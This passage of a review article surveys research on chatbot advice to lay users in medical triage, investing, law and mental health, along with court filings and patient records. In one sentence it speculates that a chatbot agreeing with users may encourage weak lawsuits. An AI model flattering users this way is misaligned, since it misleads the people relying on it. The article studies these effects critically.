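| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they have since withdrawn that as a general claim. The second study is the better test because it used the original cases and changed fewer things at a time.

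The replies behind the 50% under-triage rate in free text all fell only one level short, at "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. That advice is safer than the score suggests, provided that a sick patient reads the whole plan and follows it. Across all the free-text replies, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to find out or report, and 37% asked a question, but a test that stops after one message doesn't include the patient's answer.

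The reply shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not access it in their region. They tested other models instead and never examined the crisis banner. The two teams also disagree about how urgently patients needed care. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whom ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The physician who reviewed replies for Fraile Navarro, and who is also a coauthor, did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the 33 errors were not clearly errors.

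### Patients' questions in 2024 and 2026

Other audits let chatbots answer in their own words and have physicians judge the replies. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four free chatbots on 222 questions about general medicine, women's health and children's health. Most of the questions were short, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and came from common searches. The researchers entered almost all the questions between September and December 2024. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

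The physicians called a reply problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write. The share of problematic replies ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Llama 3, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in between. The physicians called a reply unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. They rated 5% of Claude's replies unsafe, and 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's.

The gap between the two measures is large because a reply could count as problematic for being badly organised, leaving out an important fact or failing to ask a critical question. A parent who asks how to treat a baby's fever, for instance, needs to know that a fever above 38°C is an emergency in a baby under three months old. Only one physician judged each question, so the study did not measure agreement between physicians.

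Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested newer models in July 2026. They typed 150 questions about breathing and lung problems into the chatbots' ordinary websites and repeated each one in a new conversation several days later. Two respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing their source, using a panel's list of essential points and dangerous errors for each question.

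| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Clinically consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The chatbots did not have to choose a letter, so the main objection to the ChatGPT Health test is much weaker here, though they still could not get more information from the patient. A third of the questions described emergencies, a far higher share than real users would ask about, so ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3% does not mean that one in thirty of its everyday answers is dangerous. The high-risk row is the most useful for someone with severe symptoms. Even the best of the three chatbots advised too little urgency for 4 of the 50 emergencies.

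### A lifetime of financial advice

Questions about money often have no single right answer. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.2's advice with life-cycle theory, the branch of economics that works out how people should spread spending and investment risk over their lives. The 1,000 respondents each wrote three messages. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend and one asked how to invest. The researchers kept the messages of 952 people after screening out AI-written and very vague ones, and used them in a simulation of working life and retirement with job losses, market swings and taxes. For each simulated person, at each age, they took these steps:

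1. They chose messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own.
2. They sent the messages to GPT-5.2 and used a second language model to turn its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
3. They applied those choices, simulated the year's income and investment returns, and repeated the process for the next year.

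People who followed the advice almost all invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share of their money in stocks as they aged past 45. On both counts they were closer to the theory than the survey respondents were in real life. The details of the advice were cruder, as GPT-5.2 tended to recommend round numbers and simple withdrawal rules. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of restoring the intended mix.

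Another test had much less favourable results. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026), researchers at Rice, Michigan State and Berkeley asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage hypothetical household investments. All four recommended a small number of assets, mostly large technology companies with rising share prices and a prominent place in the news. The two studies' results may differ because the chatbots were asked different questions. Most people in the Choukhmane survey wanted general guidance on investing, for which a diversified fund is the standard answer, while a request to pick investments may produce a list of well-known companies.

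### What people ask and how the model answers

GPT-5.2's advice also differed between groups. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation using only men's messages, average wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher than when they used only women's. There were similar gaps between people with high and low financial literacy, and between those who had and had not used AI for financial guidance before. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer equities to women and to people with low financial literacy, and less saving to people new to AI advice.

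Such a gap can arise because the groups ask different things, which economists call demand, or because the model treats them differently, which they call supply. To separate the two for gender, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". If *A* is the average share of equities that GPT-5.2 recommends, the gap divides into two parts:

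- demand: *A*(men's messages, labelled "man") − *A*(women's messages, labelled "man")
- supply: *A*(women's messages, labelled "man") − *A*(women's messages, labelled "woman")

The first part of the gap comes from changing the messages under the same label, and the second comes from changing the label on the same messages. The two parts add up to the whole gap. For example, if the recommended share were 66% for men and 60% for women, then under the published split of two-thirds to one-third, four of the six percentage points would come from the messages and two from the label.

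For individual shares and cryptocurrency, the whole gender gap came from the messages. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

A developer could remove the supply part by training the model to ignore gender where it is irrelevant. The demand part is harder to remove. Some of it may reflect real differences in what people want, and the model should respond to those. The rest may come from users not knowing what to mention, which a more accurate model would not fix.

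### One answer that changes the portfolio

Financial advisers usually ask how much risk a client is willing to take. People do not answer consistently, which matters if the advice depends heavily on the reply. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Same Person, Different Advice*, using data from a US survey in which the same households were asked the same question in 2007 and 2009. Of the people who answered both times, 41% changed their choice among the four options.

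In October 2026, the researchers gave the profiles of 800 of these households to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each profile listed the person's age, education, income and wealth. The researchers sent each profile twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else.

When a person's answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Sending an identical profile twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation explains little of that change. Advice for people under 40 moved about twice as much as advice for people aged 60 or over, partly because the younger group changed their answers more often.

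Some movement is reasonable, since a client's attitude to risk should affect the advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard result from the theory of testing. It gives the fraction of a change in the answer that an adviser should treat as a real change in attitude:

(ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, 0.47, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict, 0.21. The result is 0.26 ÷ 0.79, or about a third. By this measure, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. The estimate assumes that all the change between 2007 and 2009 was noise, but there was a financial crisis between the two interviews, and some people had probably become more cautious. Assuming that the answer is more reliable lowers the range to 1.4 to 1.8 times.

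Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had the bad side effect of raising the recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the client's answer differed by one level from the previous one, and when an adviser asked about it, the client said they had ticked the wrong box. This reduced the unwanted change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client said that the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully. Real clients may answer less clearly than the scripted ones.

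Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that models based their investment advice mainly on stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to age, income, or how soon the client would need the money. These factors should have had much more influence, because suitable advice depends on how much loss a client can afford as well as how much they say they can tolerate. A retired person with few savings may be happy to take risks but unable to recover from a crash.

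The models' advice can also sound more tailored than it is. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* tested leading models on the same household's investment problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The explanations mentioned local conditions, but the recommendations were nearly uniform across countries and depended more on the model than on where the household lived.

### Legal answers and invented cases

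Ignoring the user's country is a more obvious mistake in law, where an answer that is right in one jurisdiction may be wrong in another. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025) took 250 real questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group where verified legal experts advise the public. They put the questions to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek R1. Three practising lawyers graded the answers for accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity.

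Many answers were well structured and of high quality. Others cited nonexistent court cases, described the wrong legal procedure or gave advice that could harm the person who asked. The researchers point out that models learn law mostly from English-language texts about other countries, while Bangladeshi law combines statutes and British-derived common law with Islamic and customary rules. A lay reader would struggle to notice when an answer relied on a foreign rule.

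The researchers also had a language model grade the same answers. Its grades showed no difference between the four chatbots, whereas the lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher. Audits that rely on AI graders, a common shortcut, may therefore miss differences that a specialist would consider important.

Specialist legal tools, like general chatbots, can produce invented authorities. Aftahee and colleagues cite an earlier test of research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers, in which 17% to 33% of answers contained false information. Lawyers are expected to check such output, but a tenant or an employee may not know how.

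These results are weak evidence of how often today's best models invent cases. GPT-4.1 Mini was small and cheap even when it was new, and questions about Bangladeshi law are probably harder for chatbots than questions about American or English law. But Bangladesh has about 40,000 lawyers for more than 165 million people, so many people who ask a chatbot there have no lawyer to compare it with.

### Different mental health advice for clinicians and patients

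In psychiatry, experts often disagree about the right treatment. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) therefore audited 41 models by recording what each one recommended, without an answer key. The researchers wrote each of 19 cases in three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each message ended with an open request for recommendations or a question about one kind of treatment, such as medication. The models produced 35,055 replies.

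The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

| Who seemed to be writing | Open request | Question about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

The models usually recommended the drug when a patient asked about medication, so they could evidently connect it with the patient's description, but they rarely mentioned it when a patient did not ask about medication. Of the 41 models, 25 recommended it in every reply to a clinician's open request and in no reply to a patient's. Lay users who were told about the drug usually learned that they would need a prescriber, and clinicians were much more likely to get a dose.

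Answering the two groups differently is reasonable, because a patient cannot prescribe a stimulant and should not choose a dose alone. But a patient who never hears that an approved drug exists cannot ask a doctor about it. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reflect this omission, because nothing in the reply is false.

The writer's role may not explain the whole difference. The clinician's messages used clinical shorthand and named the diagnosis, while the patient's were informal and had spelling mistakes. Some models may have responded to the diagnosis or the style. Real patients and clinicians also differ in these ways, so the result is still relevant to the advice lay users receive.

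Chatbots recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to lay users (caregivers and patients), compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. Only 14% of replies to lay users included a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

### Human experts rarely take the same test

A score of 88% is hard to interpret without knowing what a human would have scored. Ramaswamy, Draelos and Xiao all had physicians set the standard or grade the replies, but none had other physicians answer the same questions, so the physicians were correct by definition. Fraile Navarro's study suggests that physicians might not score perfectly either. On 15 replies chosen because their grading was in dispute, the reviewing physician's own choice of care fell within the official range only six times. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but it shows that some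 apparent AI errors are disagreements between doctors.

In one of the few direct tests, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) report in *ALLMTS* that five experienced telephone triage nurses chose the right level of care 94.4% of the time on 50 written cases. GPT-5.2 was right 47% of the time on the full set of 566 cases, which included those 50, and most of its errors were too cautious. The test conditions favoured the nurses. They were helping to validate the cases, which tested the guidelines that such nurses use, while GPT-5.2 had to choose among finely divided levels of care without seeing those guidelines. The researchers had also built a system that competes with GPT-5.2.

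Human advisers look less impressive in finance. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The advisers tended to recommend what they would have chosen for themselves. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients, though one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern.

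The researchers projected the growth of £100,000 over 20 years. It reached £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI one. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year reduced the human figure to £190,300, removing nearly all of the advantage. The comparison leaves out the other work the fee covers, such as dealing with tax or dissuading a client from selling in a panic. The ten clients were also wealthy, unlike most people who ask a chatbot because they cannot afford an adviser.

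Matthias Rumpf and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the language model in their study was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as either professional or lay advisers. The humans were not necessarily right, however, since an earlier experiment with only human advisers, reported by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues in *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, found that both professional and lay advisers broadly followed portfolio theory but were also influenced by their own characteristics and investments. An AI adviser may therefore base a portfolio too much on the client's stated risk tolerance, while a human adviser may base it too much on their own tastes.

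### Which errors newer models still make

Audits go out of date quickly. Companies have since replaced all four chatbots in the 222-question test, and ChatGPT Health has changed since January 2026. The rates of unsafe replies in 2024 (5% to 13%) and of major safety errors in July 2026 (3.3% to 10%) do not show whether chatbots have improved, because the two teams used different questions and definitions, and the later test had far more emergencies. Measuring progress requires testing old and new models on the same cases.

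In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka and two other researchers tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, on 45 real patients' cases. They gave each model every case ten times between January 2025 and January 2026. Accuracy did not improve overall from older to newer models, and the best result, 74%, came from o1-mini, one of the older ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on made 217 errors in 450 attempts, and in 216 of them it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Across all the models, 70% of the errors were on cases where self-care was the right advice.

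Needless appointments waste time and money, but they are less dangerous than missed emergencies. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, and nearly every model recognised both every time, so the test cannot show whether newer models miss fewer emergencies.

Some errors seem to have become rare. In the mental health audit, 541 replies mentioned treating anxiety with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said the drug was not the first choice. The two exceptions came from the older models GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Fraile Navarro's second study, all six models directed the ketoacidosis patient who had test results to an emergency department every time, whatever the format.

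The errors that persist involve poor judgement more than missing facts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both in use in October 2026, recommended no stocks to every client who reported being unwilling to take risks, whatever their age or wealth. GPT-5.6 Terra's financial advice had much the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2's. The Bangladeshi test used older models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones still invent legal cases for lay users.

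Changes to the software around a model can matter more than a newer model. GPT-5.2 scored 47% alone and 95% within Janiszewski's system. The system made the model select a clinical guideline and answer its questions one at a time, then used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a level of care. The cases were written to test the guidelines it used, so the system would probably do less well on messages that patients write themselves. It also worked from a nurse's organised notes, which a person typing into ChatGPT does not have.

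## Records of real use in courts, clinics and online

Court files, clinic records and online posts can show what people did after a chatbot replied, when their own money, home or health was at stake, whereas an audit covers only the reply. No researcher chose these people's problems, and the largest of these records cover millions of cases.

Records have two weaknesses that experiments avoid by assigning people to groups at random. People choose whether to use AI, so users may already differ from non-users. For example, someone may draft a lawsuit with ChatGPT because their case is unusually weak and several lawyers have turned it down. Records also don't show what the same person would have done without AI.

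### More lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. For about two decades, roughly 11% of them involved pro se litigants, who go to court without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reported that the 2026 count had reached 29,323 by May.

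Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. But the pattern is what one would expect if AI had made lawsuits easier to write. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to sue, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The growth was mainly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which a change in one court's rules could not explain.

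Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to explain why some kinds of case changed and others did not. A person hires a lawyer if the lawyer's value to them, *V*, is at least the price, *p*. *V* includes both the better result the person expects and the effort they save. AI makes it easier to do the work alone, which lowers *V* by some amount, *a*. People stop hiring lawyers if their *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a*. Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 and is worth $5,500 to a tenant. If AI lowers that value by $1,000, the tenant is better off going to court alone. A company that values its patent lawyer at $100,000 will still hire one. Easier drafting can also lead people to sue who otherwise would not have.

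AI replaces a lawyer only for people who would otherwise have hired one. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer. But the number of federal cases with lawyers stayed roughly constant, which suggests that most of the additional plaintiffs without lawyers would not otherwise have sued. The totals would also look the same if many people had given up their lawyers and new clients had taken their places.

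Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a University of Miami study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. It was already averaging 13.06% in the last four quarters before the release, so AI cannot account for the whole increase. The 16.94% figure is not directly comparable with Shah and Levy's 16.8%, because it is an average over nearly three years, theirs is for 2025 alone, and the two studies excluded different kinds of case.

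The rise was steeper in Australia's Federal Court, which assigned 861 cases involving people without lawyers to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures do not show whether AI contributed to the rise.

### Finding AI's writing in court papers

For more direct evidence, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The sample had 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026 (95% confidence interval about 13% to 24%). The sample included lawyers' complaints and relatively few from people without lawyers, so the 18% figure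 does not measure how many people without lawyers use AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises this use of a detector. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy contained no legal text. Detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by native speakers, and they miss paraphrased AI text. In one test, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

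In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints as AI-written, which largely answers the concern about legal text. The result is less reassuring for non-native speakers without lawyers, because the sample included few complaints by people representing themselves. If Pangram missed paraphrased AI text, the true share of AI-written complaints is higher than 18%.

Cohen-Sasson used a more transparent method, scoring 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers for three features of AI writing: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. All the complaints were in civil rights cases or a broad group of other cases under federal statutes. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of high scores before its release from the share afterward. The difference was 13.9 percentage points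 for complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

State courts, which handle nearly all US cases, may receive more AI writing than federal ones. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford University study of civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties, Santa Clara and San Francisco. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The researchers had to calibrate their detectors because ordinary ones work poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate.

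No detector can show whether a person asked a chatbot to build the whole case or only to tidy the grammar. Detectors also miss people who get their strategy from ChatGPT and write it up in their own words.

### How the cases end

Shah and Levy found little sign that AI has led people to bring weaker cases, though this might be expected if AI makes suing cheaper. The table shows the outcomes of cases with a pro se litigant that ended within 180 days.

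| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The person without a lawyer lost | 19% | 13% |
| The person without a lawyer won | under 1% | under 1% |

Limiting the comparison to 180 days accounts for recent cases having had less time to finish. It also leaves out long disputes, which may have changed in other ways.

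Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that seemed AI-written with others from the same period, using only those that people had written freely.

| Measure | AI-flagged | Not flagged | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 | Yes |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% | Yes |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% | Yes |
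| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% | No |
| Plaintiff appeared in the data for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% | Yes |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% | No |

The AI-flagged complaints had more citations but did somewhat worse. The win rates are weak evidence, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment and the plaintiff won about three of them. The higher dismissal rate is consistent with Shah and Levy's nearly stable totals, because if one complaint in seven has a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

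AI did not necessarily make these cases worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may supply citations when a federal judge wants a plausible account of the facts. Alternatively, people may be filing weak cases that they once would not have bothered to write up, perhaps encouraged by a chatbot that agrees with them. If so, the complaint may be as good as the case allows. The records are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The flag will also have mislabeled some human writing as AI and some AI writing as human, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

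First-time plaintiffs, meaning those whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, filed a disproportionate share of the flagged complaints, so a few habitual litigants using a new tool do not explain the pattern. Cohen-Sasson estimated from plaintiffs' names that women filed 19.7% of the flagged complaints and 15.0% of the rest, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Fee-waiver records give little support to the common argument that AI advice helps people who cannot afford a professional. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who declare that they cannot pay it. These people were not clearly more common among the AI-flagged plaintiffs, and their share of all plaintiffs without lawyers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. However, many people can pay a $405 filing fee but not a lawyer's bill, so the new plaintiffs may still have been unable to afford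 a lawyer.

### Whether reaching court is a benefit without more wins

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, which AI has widened, from access to a legal remedy. When more people can draft legal documents, more can still obtain remedies even if the success rate does not rise. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, although the proportion of cases that settled barely changed. The records do not show what those settlements were worth. Cohen-Sasson adds that people value being heard by a court even if they lose.

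Courts and opposing parties bear part of the burden. By mid-2025, cases with a pro se (self-represented) litigant averaged 23.3 docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court had risen by 158%, while Congress fixes the number of judges. Opposing parties have to pay for their replies. Courts have also fined some plaintiffs for citing invented cases.

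For someone who would otherwise have dropped a valid claim, even a modest settlement is probably a gain. AI is less likely to benefit someone who gives up a lawyer to use it. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found people without lawyers got worse results than people with them, even in the same court and type of case. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, which would explain some of that gap, but nothing in either set of records suggests that AI has closed it.

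### Acting on legal advice without a reported check

Court files do not show whether people checked what the chatbot told them. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked for evidence of checking in people's own accounts on Reddit. They collected posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in three legal forums and three AI forums, then narrowed them to 10,289 using keywords such as "lawyer" and "lawsuit". A language model picked out posts whose writers seemed to have used AI on their own real legal problems. Two of the researchers reviewed its selection and kept 153 accounts after merging duplicates.

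The team read each account and coded it for the area of law, what the AI did, the risks involved, any checking, the outcome and other features. Two doctoral researchers in law separately recoded 30 of the posts. Their agreement was fairly good on checking (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poor on types of risk (0.36).

In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer reported checking the AI's advice independently. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users about it while there was still time to change course. In at least 63%, the writer mentioned doing neither.

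Much of the reported checking was weak. Fifteen writers, more than half of those who checked independently, did so by comparing the answers of several chatbots. One made the models "argue with each other". Chatbots can share the same errors, so their agreement is limited evidence. People who asked Reddit got the most replies in the forums where they were least likely to find legal expertise. Posts drew an average of 38.4 replies in the AI forums and 2.5 in the legal forums, but only 11.3% of replies in the AI forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums.

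Owens and colleagues acknowledge that writers who did not mention checking may still have done it. The JUSTICE survey supports this possibility, because only about 6% of its chatbot users had relied on nothing else for their legal dispute. Even so, a person may talk to a friend, read a government website and ask a chatbot without checking the chatbot's answer against the other two.

Where the outcome was clear, most writers said that AI had helped them. Owens and colleagues report about 20 favourable accounts for every unfavourable one, though their breakdown by type of opponent implies a ratio closer to 11 to 1. Neither ratio reliably measures how well the advice works, since people are more likely to post about a victory. A benefit from drafting documents is more plausible. AI drafted one in 77% of the accounts, and several writers said that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take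 them seriously for the first time. One landlord reportedly waived a fee within minutes. Such a letter can work even if its legal argument is wrong, as long as the recipient doesn't consult a lawyer. Favourable accounts were about half as common when the opponent had a lawyer (25.8%) as when neither side did (50.0%).

### When AI and the doctor disagree

Patients who ask AI about their symptoms and also see a doctor can compare the two answers. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 adults in China about such experiences and then surveyed 546 people in January 2026.

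In the survey, people who reported more agreement between AI and their doctor trusted doctors more, as did people who said AI had helped them understand the doctor's reasoning. The links were modest. With the other measures held constant, one extra point on the five-point scale for agreement was associated with 0.15 more points of trust, and one extra point for understanding with 0.20.

The evidence about disagreement between AI and doctors comes from the interviews, in which most people treated it as a reason to ask questions or see another doctor. One had learned from AI that irrigation might relieve an infected gum. When the dentist recommended pulling the tooth, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. In a more serious case, AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles, while a doctor, seeing no rash, recommended a breast examination. A second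 doctor later confirmed that shingles was possible. The patient lost some trust in the first doctor but kept going to doctors for confirmation and treatment.

Many interviewees hid their use of AI from their doctors for fear of offending them, so the doctors could not correct the chatbot's advice. Those who mentioned it generally got fuller explanations.

These results provide almost no evidence about replacing clinicians with AI, because Ding and Wang surveyed only people who had seen one in the previous six months. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so respondents may already have trusted their doctor, which made them more likely to notice when AI agreed. Agreement also doesn't prove that the doctor and the AI are both right, especially if the patient had told the AI what the doctor thought.

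### Whether people follow a symptom tool

Online symptom checkers keep records of the advice they give. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website owned by Infermedica, the company behind the study. Between January and August 2025, visitors could choose a questionnaire or a chatbot built on a language model, both of which used the same medical software to reach their conclusions. An optional survey at the end asked users what they intended to do.

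| Advice from the tool | Chatbot users who planned to follow it | Questionnaire users who planned to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| See a doctor | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Go to an emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The chatbot's lead over the questionnaire may not be real, because the two groups of survey respondents could differ in many ways besides the tool they used. Of the people who started a chatbot session, 54% finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Among those who finished, 31.2% of chatbot users answered the survey, compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users.

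Strikingly few people in either group planned to follow urgent advice. Some may have been trying the tool out of curiosity, and others may have worried about the cost. The tool may also have been too cautious. No clinician reviewed the cases, so some people who ignored the advice may have been right.

In older studies, patients reported more directly whether a symptom checker would have changed their plans. In *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 494 people in a British doctor's waiting room gave their views on Ada, the app that improved choices in the German trial. Of these, 86.0% said it would have changed nothing, 12.8% would have chosen less urgent care, and 1.2% would have gone to an emergency department instead. Of the 600 patients in *Patient's Perception of Digital Symptom Assessment Technologies in Rheumatology*, 80.3% would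 have done nothing differently after using Ada, 11.3% would have seen a doctor earlier, and 1.2% would have seen one later.

Everyone in these two studies was already a patient, so the studies could not measure how many people such a tool keeps at home. Marecka and colleagues cite larger effects among people who had been planning an emergency visit. A tool in an Australian health system directed more than half of these people to less urgent care, and one at a Portuguese insurer did so for 48%.

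*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, notes that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care have relied largely on stated intentions. People do not always act on these intentions. Cotte and colleagues tracked the care patients actually received after using an AI symptom tool. According to a summary by Xi (2026) on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately.

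### Google's history-taking AI in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of Google's AMIE that Sivanathan and colleagues describe. The researchers ran it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025, and could compare the AI's diagnoses with the actual ones. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them completed both the chat and the visit, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

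AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, asks questions before offering any assessment, and keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and of the facts it still needs. It then summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it before suggesting what the problem might be. Ordinary chatbots often fail to follow these steps.

Eight weeks after each visit, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it among its top three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

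AMIE's score is more impressive because the doctors had examined the patients and AMIE had not. But the doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, which could have influenced both their own diagnoses and the final ones in the records. The standard was therefore not fully independent of AMIE.

The study tested AI that assisted doctors rather than replacing them. After each chat, the supervising physician reviewed it with the patient and corrected any errors, and every patient then saw a doctor. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, although Live Well News reports that they corrected or added to up to six and noted one invented statement. With only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study admitted only patients with a single, non-emergency complaint, and it excluded pregnant women and people seeking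 help with their mental health. It had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

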